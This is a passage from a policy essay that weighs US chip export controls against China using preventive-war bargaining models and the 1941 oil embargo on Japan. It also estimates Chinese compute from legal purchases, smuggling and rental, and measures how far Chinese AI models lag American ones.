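But B is rising. Suppose A's chance of winning falls to 0.2 tomorrow. A war then would be worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to A, so B would have no reason to offer A more than that. Even if B gives up all of today's prize, peace is worth at most 1.1 to A, so A fights. B would promise A 0.7 tomorrow to avoid this war, but A knows B would break the promise.

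Now suppose A can use denial to keep its chance of winning tomorrow at 0.5. A can then expect 0.4 tomorrow, and peace can give it as much as 1.4. A deal exists as long as carrying out denial takes less than 0.1 from A's payoff.

B can gain from this too. If denial reduces A's payoff by 0.05, B has to give up 0.95 of today's prize to make peace as good as war for A. B then keeps 0.05 today and gets 0.6 tomorrow, a total of 0.65, compared with 0.5 from war. Fearon points out that a rising state may even want to limit its own strength for this reason. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals take some as well, which diplomats called "compensation". So China could in principle benefit from being slowed down, but only if the United States would otherwise have gone to war.

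### How large a shift it takes

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that several apparently different causes of war depend on large, rapid shifts in power. In one of his models the two sides bargain over a prize in every period, without end, and a war destroys a fraction d of everything in dispute. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining state fights when

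(fall in its chance of winning) × (1 − d) > d

If war destroys a tenth of what is at stake, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys 30 per cent, the fall must be about 43 points, and if it destroys half, no fall is large enough.

The prevention view faces a serious difficulty because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and a full-scale war could destroy far more than half of what they are competing for. Levy notes that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to stop either from getting the bomb. A preventive war over AI would make sense only to leaders who believed they could keep it small, or who feared that AI would let the other side disable their nuclear forces.

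The speed at which power shifts also matters. Powell discusses an earlier model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. If each small concession shifts power only slightly, the weaker side gives way little by little and nobody fights. War can come when a single concession shifts power suddenly, as the loss of a mountain pass might. Chips are like that territory, since selling them strengthens the buyer in later bargaining. If AI makes a country stronger roughly in proportion to its compute, the two governments can keep adjusting to each other. But if one more generation of models could give its owner a decisive advantage, neither can safely let the other build it first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, places a significant risk of war in the period just before one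 state develops it.

### How denial can make the target attack

B may also decide to fight. War today is worth 0.5 to B. If A's denial is so harsh that A would win a war tomorrow with probability 0.9, B can expect only 0.2 tomorrow, so it will fight unless peace gives it at least 0.3 today. The table shows what each side needs today to prefer peace, leaving out A's losses from denial.

| Denial | A's chance tomorrow | A gets tomorrow | A needs today | B gets tomorrow | B needs today | Can they agree? |
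|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | No |
| Weak | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0 | No |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | Yes |
| Harsh | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Yes, if B gets at least 0.3 today |

Weak denial fails because A still needs more than the whole of today's prize. Harsh denial leaves plenty of room for a deal, and A would do well to offer one, since it could give B 0.3 today and still end up with 1.5 before the cost of denial. But a government that has just imposed a harsh embargo may not want to make concessions, especially if it thinks its rival is too weak to attack. A also cannot easily satisfy B by offering to relax the embargo tomorrow, because A will be stronger then and have less reason to keep its word.

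McCormack and Pascoe (2017) modelled this problem in *Sanctions and Preventive War* and found that sanctions can smooth out shifts in power that would otherwise lead to preventive war. According to Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, the sanctions in the model hurt both economies but shift military power towards the country that imposes them. Moderate sanctions make war less likely, but weak ones can leave the shift in power largely unchanged, and very destructive ones can drive the target to arm quickly or to attack before the sanctions take effect.

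One of their cases is Iran during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. Iran's forces depended on Western weapons, and Western governments stopped supplying parts. By the end of the war only 12 of Iran's original 500 helicopters could still fly, and Iran had received 184 of the 1,500 tanks it had ordered before the war. This is good evidence that denial can weaken an army that relies on foreign equipment, but weaker evidence that denial prevented a war, because Iran was already fighting one and nobody knows whether the United States would have attacked a stronger Iran.

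### When being good at denial backfires

States also slow their rivals by force. In *Hassling*, the political scientist Peter Schram (2021) studies military operations that weaken a rising state without starting a full war. In 2007, for example, Israel bombed a nuclear reactor that Syria was building in secret. Schram shows that such attacks can prevent a larger war by removing the reason for it, though many scholars and officials worry that they will escalate. His other cases are American operations against Iraq from 1991 to 2003 and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014. Both ended in full-scale invasions, which hassling may have delayed but did not prevent. Russia's invasion came the year after Schram's article appeared.

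In an earlier paper, *When Deterrence Fails*, Schram (2020) found that a state can be worse off for being better at hassling. In December 1998 the United States bombed Iraqi weapons sites for four days because Saddam Hussein had obstructed international inspectors. Schram suggests that this success made Saddam bolder in the years before the United States invaded in 2003. Saddam could expect another few days of bombing if he kept the inspectors out, so he took a risk that he might have avoided if he had thought invasion was the only American alternative.

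Schram describes two ways this can happen. A rising state may be willing to arm faster because doing so adds little to the risk of war. Or its opponent may become too predictable to bluff, so the rising state can work out exactly how far it can go. He cites similar results by McCormack and Pascoe on the uses of sanctions, and the dangers probably apply to sanctions too. If Chinese leaders are confident that Washington will answer each AI advance with another Commerce Department rule and nothing worse, they can invest more boldly than if they had to guess.

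In Schram's model, both sides can see how much the rising state is investing. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), asked what happens if the rising state can hide its investment. The threat of preventive war is usually enough to deter an arms programme that is in plain view. But a state that can keep its programme secret may be tempted to present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack on ambiguous evidence, even if the suspected programme does not exist. Their example was the invasion of Iraq.

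Their argument gives some reason to worry about controls that drive the chip trade underground. American officials learn from licence applications who is buying advanced chips and where the chips will go, whereas smugglers try to leave no record. A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs so much electricity, but satellite images cannot show what its owners are training. Controls that made American estimates of Chinese compute less reliable could make Washington more fearful even while slowing China down.

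### The fear of being cut off

Liberal theorists expect trade to promote peace because war would interrupt it. Realists answer that dependence makes a state vulnerable, so it may try to seize what it needs. Dale Copeland, who teaches international relations at the University of Virginia, thinks each side is right under different conditions, according to *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, a review of one of his books. A dependent state has good reason to keep the peace while it expects trade to continue. If it comes to expect that others will cut it off, it foresees economic and then military decline, and may begin to see war as the lesser evil.

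In this theory, the embargo, or the expectation of one, causes the decline that the target fears. That is the last row of the table seen from B's side. Copeland disagrees with McCormack and Pascoe less than he might seem to, because they mostly focus on different governments.

The Independent Institute's review of Copeland's later book, *A World Safe for Commerce*, gives an example from the Cold War. After Richard Nixon offered the Soviet Union a trade deal in 1972, the Soviets briefly became more cautious in Vietnam and let the United States take the lead in ending the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. When scandal at home kept the Americans from delivering on the deal, the Soviets increased their support for North Vietnam and intervened in several African countries. They had many other reasons for these actions, so the example is suggestive at most.

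The political scientist Erik Gartzke objects that Copeland's contrast between past and future trade adds little, since a government deciding whether to fight compares what it expects from war with what it expects from peace, regardless of its past trade. This is a fair criticism of the theory's originality, but the warning about embargoes still holds, because a government that no longer expects to trade has less to lose by fighting.

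### Oil for Japan, 1940 and 1941

Japan had been at war in China since 1937. It depended on the United States for about 80 per cent of its oil imports, according to Defense Media Network's *The "Noose Around Japan's Neck"*. Washington ended its commercial treaty with Japan in January 1940, and in July Congress passed the Export Control Act. American officials used the act to control materials such as oil, chemicals and aircraft parts (Marks 2023, *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*). They restricted aviation fuel that summer and stopped all sales of scrap iron in the autumn, after Japanese troops entered northern Indochina. But Japan could still buy ordinary oil.

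In July 1941 the Vichy French government let Japan occupy southern Indochina, which brought Japanese forces within reach of British Malaya and the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. On 26 July President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. A Japanese buyer now needed both an export licence for oil and permission to pay for it with frozen dollars. The committee that could release the money, dominated by Assistant Secretary of State Dean Acheson, released none. According to Friar Musings' *Unintended Consequences* (2026), part of a blog series on the war, Japan's oil reserves would have lasted 18 to 24 months, or less if the fighting spread.

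The Japanese government soon felt the pressure. In an address of 12 September, held by the state archive JACAR, the war minister told students to economise because fuel was short. On 5 November Japan's leaders agreed to give negotiations until early December. On 1 December, according to Friar Musings' *From Dialogue to War*, the cabinet told the emperor that the talks had failed, and he approved the decision for war without objecting. Six days later Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor.

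American leaders had expected different results from an oil cutoff. On 24 July, Roosevelt said publicly that if the United States had cut off Japan's oil, Japan would probably have moved against the Dutch East Indies a year earlier and there would have been war. Acheson thought a complete cutoff was safe. The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* quotes his view that "no rational Japanese" could expect an attack on the United States to end in anything but disaster. The war did end in disaster for Japan, but Acheson was wrong to assume that this prospect would prevent an attack. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) concludes that the Americans overrated sanctions as a deterrent and underrated the part that fear and honour played in Japanese decisions, while the Japanese underrated how determined Americans would be once attacked.

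### Why historians still disagree

Roosevelt may never have decided to stop all of Japan's oil. According to *1941년 미국의 대일 자산 동결 조치에서 실질적 대일 금수 조치까지* (안, 2024), a Korean study of the asset freeze, the two standard accounts agree that American leaders meant some oil to keep flowing. The historian Irvine Anderson blamed a "bureaucratic tangle" for the total cutoff, and Jonathan Utley blamed Acheson. In Utley's account, summarised in Friar Musings' *The Financial Freeze* (2026), American leaders planned to ration oil to show Japan who controlled the supply. Secretary of State Cordell Hull learned only in September how far Acheson had gone, and by then he feared that resuming sales would send the wrong signal.

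Lehmann (2009) argues instead that the embargo was deliberate, part of an American strategy begun just after the First World War to make Japan dependent on American oil and then exploit that dependence. Historians have also long disagreed about Roosevelt's role. Pash recounts in *The China Card* that Charles Beard accused the president of secretly manoeuvring Japan into war, while Herbert Feis put more weight on rigid diplomacy and infighting among officials.

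If Anderson or Utley is right, the United States accidentally imposed harsh denial when it had intended moderate denial. That should worry anyone who wants to keep today's controls moderate, because BIS can also make them more or less severe through its licence reviews.

Washington Free Beacon's *U.S. Sanctions Did Not Provoke Pearl Harbor* argues that the embargo did not cause the war, because Japan was set on dominating East Asia and would not let the United States stand in its way. Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931, long before anyone restricted its oil. That ambition helps explain why the two countries were in conflict, but not why Japan attacked in December 1941. The American naval buildup, as well as the embargo, made waiting look worse to Japanese planners. They expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of American strength in 1941 to about 30 per cent by 1944, because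 the United States was building so many ships.

Levy regards Japan as an important exception, since weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger ones that are pulling further ahead. Copeland can explain the exception well, since Japan expected to decline unless it gave up conquests that its army refused to abandon. McCormack and Pascoe can also explain it, as a case of sanctions so severe that the target preferred to fight. Japan had an immediate need, and in late November Hull asked it to withdraw from China and Indochina before normal trade could resume.

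The eighteen months before the freeze fit either theory. Partial restrictions did not bring war with the United States, which supports the idea that moderate denial is safer. But Japanese leaders also learned from them that more might follow, and some used the time to prepare.

### What this means for Taiwan

People who worry that chip controls could lead to war often compare chips with oil. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, quotes a commentator who thought controlling advanced chipmaking might be like controlling oil in the last century. Copeland (2022), in *When Trade Leads to War*, drew a direct parallel with 1941. He wrote that if Chinese leaders suspected Washington was about to cut them off from Taiwanese chips, they might decide to take the island to avoid long-term decline. Two months earlier, in June 2022, a prominent Chinese economist had said that China should seize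 Taiwan's chip factories if the United States imposed sanctions like those on Russia.

Copeland also thought that China's dependence on Taiwanese chips was restraining it. After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan that month, China fired missiles and held large exercises, but it aimed most of its economic measures at Taiwanese farm goods and left the chip trade alone. He advised the Biden administration to assure Beijing that it could keep buying Taiwanese chips, even if it could not buy the Dutch machines to make its own.

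Six weeks later the administration barred Chinese customers from the advanced AI chips that TSMC makes. China has not attacked Taiwan in the four years since. This counts somewhat against the more alarming version of Copeland's argument, but the controls were never as severe as the oil embargo. Chinese companies could still buy most ordinary chips, and chips already in data centres keep working, unlike fuel, which a navy uses up. The controls are more like the 1940 restrictions on aviation fuel and scrap iron than the 1941 freeze.

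Conquest would also gain China much less than it gained Japan. Japanese troops could capture an oil field and pump from it, though the retreating owners wrecked some of the wells. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) points out that TSMC's factories need Dutch machines, German optics, American software and Japanese chemicals, all of which would stop coming after an invasion. ASML and TSMC can reportedly also disable the most advanced machines remotely. Pham and Scholten call this arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the formation of Roman soldiers with locked shields, because no supplier could protect Taiwan alone.

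They nevertheless think the controls make an attack more likely over time. Dependence deters China only while it has something to lose, as Fishman's contrast between attrition and deterrence implies, and each restriction pushes it to develop a substitute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that TSMC's advanced chips are worth 10 a year to the United States and 8 to China. Each country would lose that amount if a war destroyed the factories. If controls cut the value of the chips China can buy to 3, China would lose only 3 in the same war, while the United States would still lose 10. A Chinese general who wanted to hurt the United States might then see the factories as a target, even if China could never run them.

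American efforts to build chips at home may also weaken deterrence. Pham and Scholten argue that the United States would be less willing to defend Taiwan's factories if it no longer needed them. They prefer to spread production among allies, for example through TSMC's plants in Arizona, while keeping the network dependent on many countries.

The opposing argument is that controls lower the risk of war by keeping China's armed forces weaker and giving Taiwan and its friends time to prepare. Advanced chips are useful for autonomous weapons, surveillance and military planning. Pham and Scholten accept that this argument has some merit. They report that China has about 15 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power and the United States 74 per cent, and that China is unlikely to have a working EUV machine before 2030, according to credible assessments. If an attack is most likely in the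 next few years, it may be worth giving up some long-term deterrence for a present advantage. But they believe that the danger will last much longer, and that Washington has relaxed and tightened its rules too often to benefit fully from the delay.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* warns that if transformative AI is a decade or more away, China may become self-sufficient first, and the controls may have increased the danger around Taiwan for little gain. AI's rapid progress in 2026 makes such a long wait look less likely, but a shorter timeline also makes the controls more frightening for Beijing.

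The prevention view also assumes that China is the rising power and that denial slows its rise. That reasonably describes the two economies over the past forty years. In AI, however, the United States is ahead, and if American models keep improving faster than Chinese ones, China's position is getting worse. Denial would then speed up the shift in power. Chinese leaders who expected an American superintelligence within a few years might be in A's position in the original example, wondering what kind of peace they would have to accept afterwards. Attacking Taiwan's chip factories would be one of their few ways to slow the United States down.

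The controls matter mainly at the margin, in a Taiwan crisis that has begun for other reasons, when Chinese leaders are judging whether their position will be better or worse in five years. Chips would not be the main reason for a war over the island. The Communist Party claimed Taiwan decades before TSMC existed, and a declaration of independence in Taipei could start a war even if Nvidia sold China every chip it wanted.

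### Controls designed to keep the peace

A government that mainly wanted to prevent war would limit how much it denied its rival. It would try to stop sudden jumps in Chinese capability but tolerate gradual growth. It would also tell Beijing which chips would remain available, and offer it something now to make up for being weaker later. Pham and Scholten recommend narrow controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for removal, which would reassure China more than open-ended rules would.

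Parts of American policy look like limited denial. Officials have left most of the chip trade alone, and the remote-access rule allows them to approve some Chinese customers. But Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead is hard to reconcile with prevention. In the example, A needs only enough denial to make peace better than war, and going further costs more and brings B closer to attacking. American officials also have not presented the controls as a substitute for a war the United States would otherwise start.

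McCormack and Pascoe argue that analysts should compare outcomes under sanctions with what would have happened without them, rather than with conditions beforehand. China could therefore be much stronger in 2030 than it was in 2022 even if the controls had helped to keep the peace. To judge whether they had, historians would need to know whether American leaders ever considered force against Chinese AI projects, and whether Chinese leaders changed their plans for Taiwan after October 2022. Neither government is likely to release records of those discussions soon.

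## Do the controls hold China back?

Whichever theory is right, the controls matter only if they leave China with less computing power than it would otherwise have had. Nobody can observe how much it would have had without them, so analysts usually compare China with the United States instead. That comparison can overstate or understate the controls' effect.

Much of the gap in chips between America and China would exist without the controls, so a wide gap does not show that they work. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together planned to spend about $500 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese investors in AI, promised in February 2025 to spend about $53 billion over three years. European companies can buy any Nvidia chip they can afford, yet they also have far less compute than American ones.

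The controls may be holding China back even if the gap between Chinese and American models is narrow. With free access to chips, Chinese developers might have drawn level or gone ahead. They can also learn from what American companies have already done, which takes less compute than doing it first.

### How much compute each country has

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025, about three times China's 4.6 million. The figures come from shipment data and leave out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

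Counting chips overstates China's computing power because many of its chips are weak. About 1.9 million of the 4.6 million were supposed to be H20s and B20s, which Nvidia designed to stay under the American limits. Analysts therefore often convert chips into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington restricted them in April 2025. By this measure, those H20s equal only about 224,000 H100s.

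*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports a newer estimate, which the research group Epoch AI made in October 2026. Epoch AI relied mainly on customs records, since nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. By this estimate, the United States has acquired 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78 per cent of what was added in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

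Other recent estimates are close to this one. Dan Wang estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026) that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute, and Parrack (2026) estimates about nine times in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*

Some much smaller ratios also circulate, but they cover more than AI computing. At a conference in September 2026, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering said China had 21 per cent of the world's computing capacity of all kinds and the United States had 46 per cent (Li, 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count the electrical capacity of all data centres, including those that store photographs or run bank accounts. They also found that published estimates of China's capacity differed fifteenfold.

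| Source | What it counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | AI chips, projected for the end of 2025 | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3.1 |
| 何, reporting Epoch AI | Share of AI computing power | 72% | about 10% | 7 |
| Everlyn and colleagues | Capacity of all data centres, 2026 | 56 GW | over 24 GW | 2.3 |
| Li | Share of computing of every kind | 46% | 21% | 2.2 |

For AI, seven to one is probably the best single estimate, though a range from five to one to ten to one would be safer. Taiwan's customs records show where a chip is first shipped, which is not always where it ends up.

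CSIS argues that China can train a leading model with fewer chips than the United States has, if it gathers enough of them for one company. It thought China could already match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips, and perhaps runs several times larger. If five American companies equally shared their country's 72 per cent of the world's AI compute, each would have about 14 per cent, not much more than China's total of 10 per cent. The Chinese government could nearly match any one of them by putting all the country's compute into one project, but that would leave none for other Chinese companies.

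So far China has not built on that scale at home. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest by AI computing capacity. They estimate that it has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. CSIS also expected the strategy of gathering chips from every available source to stop working eventually, since a single leading model may need millions of chips by 2030.

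### What reached China anyway

ChinaTalk's estimate is the most useful one for judging the controls because it separates the ways in which Chinese companies get compute.

| How Chinese companies got it | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese firms | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
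| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about an eighth of the world's stock, which Epoch AI puts at 20 million. Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* separately estimates how much compute China's models and users would need, and also arrives at roughly 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but it may be partly luck because the ranges are so wide. The low and high ends of the total's range match the sums of the low and high ends of the other ranges, so the total's range is too wide unless every estimate errs in the same direction.

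By this count, slightly more than half of China's compute came through smuggling and rental. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) puts the share at almost half. Washington has since let through comparatively few chips. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences by November 2026.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher central figure for smuggling alone of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the compute in China. Nearly 300,000 of these appear in indictments and press investigations, and two cases account for most of them. In the first, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, about 141,000 H100-equivalents, through a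 front company. The second involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's inspectors at first could not find about 50,000 of them, though Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If that is true, the documented total falls by more than a third, but undiscovered cases could easily make up the difference.

The trade has probably grown since. In December 2026, Nanos and colleagues of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China needed more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. An H100 needs about 1,400 watts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly 1.1 million H100s. If many of the chips were newer, they would provide more computing power than that many H100s. The 1.5 gigawatts is also about five times the electrical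 capacity that Cottier and Bye estimate for AI at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia.

Public trade statistics are also consistent with smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. For 2026, Nanos and colleagues found at least $11 billion of suspicious shipments through Southeast Asia. They believe even more chips reach China through the United States.

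Renting compute is simpler, and until November 2026 it was mostly legal. The largest known project is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60 per cent to China's compute. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows the real amount. ChinaTalk asked the four main American providers how much of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say.

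ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can train large models on chips rented overseas, because of the delay in sending data that far. This is probably wrong, because the chips that have to exchange data quickly are all in the same building, and training doesn't slow down if progress reports reach Beijing a fraction of a second late. Chinese rules against sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle. American officials took the possibility seriously. In August 2026 they were mapping how Chinese developers rent Nvidia chips overseas, after a strong new Chinese model had drawn attention to the practice (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

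### What China might have had

In November 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and a few other restricted destinations had consistently bought 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre products. If China alone had kept that share through 2025, it would have bought 2.4 to 3 million of the 12 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia made, which were roughly 60 per cent of the world's 20 million. Adding its own 904,000 gives 3.3 to 3.9 million, compared with ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million.

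On these numbers, the controls reduced China's compute by between a seventh and a quarter. They cut legal purchases by more than 80 per cent, but smuggling and rental replaced most of the lost compute.

This is only a rough guide. If ChinaTalk's low figures for smuggling and rental are right, the controls reduce China's compute by between a third and a half. If its high figures are right, they don't reduce it at all. China's share of Nvidia's sales might have fallen even without the controls, as American companies began to outbid everyone else. Chinese companies would also have bought fewer Chinese chips if they could have bought Nvidia's, so the true loss is smaller.

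The early years also lower the average. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 237,000 A800s and H800s before the October 2023 rules covered them, and those chips still worked after the rules took effect.

A count of chips also leaves out what they cost and whether developers can rely on keeping them in use. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Their owners cannot get support from Nvidia. Rented chips come with support, but Washington can cut off access to them, as the remote-access rule of November 2026 begins to do. Chinese developers may have had nearly as much compute as they would have had without the controls, but they paid more for it and did not own about a third of it.

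### How far behind Chinese models are

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are now mostly Chinese, while the best American models are closed. Studies of how far open models trail closed ones are therefore a fair guide to how far China trails the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that American companies such as Meta pioneered open-weight models, but that Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba now lead in releasing them.

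Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, on which the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Dan Wang puts the American lead over China at six to nine months. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten where they are private. The private tests are the better measure because developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or not. It also finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

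The British and American governments tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation published their joint assessment a week later. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, one test asked models to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. But it never gained full control, meaning the ability to run any code, whereas the best closed models gained it on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

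The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times.

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would see a smaller gap. This is still the right comparison for judging the controls, because a government could also switch off the safeguards on its own country's models. The evidence covers only hacking, and the overall score rests on a single test. But it suggests that an average lag of a few months can hide a much larger one in an ability that matters to armed forces and intelligence agencies. In other areas the average may overstate China's lag, since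 Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of the constraints on their industry.

### How a large gap in chips becomes a small gap in models

It may seem odd that a country with a seventh of the compute can be only months behind. But the leading developers improve so quickly that even a large disadvantage amounts to a short delay. Suppose that better algorithms and larger computers together multiply what each country can put into its best model by ten every year. If the United States has R times as much compute as China, then China reaches today's American level after

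log₁₀ R years

With R at 7, the gap is about ten months. This is at the upper end of the gaps researchers have measured, and the actual gap should be somewhat smaller than the formula gives because Chinese developers can learn from American ones.

By the same formula, if the controls cut China's compute by a quarter, they added about six weeks to its lag. If they cut it by half, they added less than four months. It was far too much to expect the controls to put China years behind, but a few months may matter if AI is changing quickly enough. If progress slowed to a factor of five a year, the same seven-to-one ratio would mean a lag of more than fourteen months.

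DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence that clever engineering can defeat the controls than many people thought. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, the basis for R1, used 2,048 H800s for less than two months. Nvidia had designed those chips for China before the October 2023 rules, and by ChinaTalk's count Chinese customers had about 116,000 of them, enough in principle to do the same run in a day. The reported figure also excludes earlier experiments. Efficiency gains mostly spread to both countries, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and American companies can use them on more chips. These gains help China reach a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help design a weapon, but do much less to close the gap with the United States.

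Learning from American models' answers is different because it helps only a developer that is behind. Anthropic says, for example, that three Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with its models. A developer that trains on good answers can skip some of the expensive trial and error that produced them. If this explains much of China's progress, Chinese models could stay close behind indefinitely without getting ahead, and the gap between the two countries' models would be a poor measure of the chip controls' effect. American companies could then widen the gap by guarding their models better, even if export rules stayed the same.

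Training one strong model is also a much smaller task than serving hundreds of millions of people. Li cites a forecast by the China Telecom Research Institute that Chinese models will process 100 quadrillion tokens, or fragments of words, in 2026. A model performs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses. If a typical model uses 30 billion parameters at a time and the chips run at 30 per cent of their 16-bit speed, that would take about 640,000 H100s running all year, close to a quarter of China's estimated compute. Corvino finds that training is still the largest use of compute and that casual users account for very little. But the institute expects more than 35 quintillion tokens by 2030, at least 350 times as many. Even if efficiency improves enormously, Chinese companies will need far more chips to serve that demand.

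The H20 is more useful to Chinese companies for running AI models for users than for training them. It has about 15 per cent of an H100's processing power but very fast memory, and according to ChinaTalk it may be better than an H100 for running models. Counting the chips China bought legally in H100-equivalents therefore understates how well it can serve users with them.

Compute may matter more as AI takes over more of the research. Parrack argues that a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and put more AI workers into its economy or armed forces. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, treats the possibility that AI systems will speed up their own improvement as central to the debate over the controls. If that happens, today's gap in chips could produce a larger gap in models than the formula suggests, because the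 models of the country with more compute would also improve faster.

### What Chinese developers say

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. In its December 2025 technical report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek wrote that the model has less knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because the company trained it with less compute.

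In May 2025 Tencent, the owner of WeChat, told investors it had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. Six months later it said it would spend less in 2025 than planned, and blamed the supply of AI chips. Tencent could apparently keep training for some time on its stockpile, but could not expand its services as fast as it wanted.

Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, described the same strain at a conference in Beijing in January 2026. He said OpenAI could devote a huge amount of compute to next-generation research, whereas his own team used most of its compute to meet customer demand. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at no more than 20 per cent. Corvino's estimate that training takes the largest share of China's compute is hard to reconcile with Lin's account, unless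 Alibaba is unusual because of its large cloud business.

These people all have reasons to complain. They can blame a shortage for a model that lags behind, and complaining may win their company more help from Beijing. But a listed company like Tencent gains nothing from telling shareholders that it cannot get supplies, and DeepSeek admits a weakness in its report that a competitor could use in its advertising. The companies' actions are better evidence than their statements. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing filings show Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the filings. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that in November 2026 researchers also found signs of Nvidia's newest restricted chips, the Blackwell series, in Chinese models. Companies pay double for smuggled chips, which they would not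 do if Chinese ones were nearly as good.

### Telling delay from failure

People who think the controls work can point to the rising American share of new compute, which was 78 per cent in early 2026, compared with 72 per cent for the whole period since 2022. China cannot yet fill the gap with its own chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, produces about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Chinese developers complain of shortages and buy American chips on the black market. Better enforcement would remedy most of the leaks. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead because authoritarian governments could use powerful AI for repression on an unprecedented scale. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells models that compete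 with Chinese ones.

Critics can answer that after four years of controls, Chinese models are less than a year behind, and about half of their compute comes through channels that the controls were supposed to close or had overlooked. American spending alone could explain the rising American share. The controls may even have helped Chinese industry by forcing it to fix its weak points, which is what a report concluded, according to *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026). If so, the United States has traded lasting leverage for a lead of a few months.

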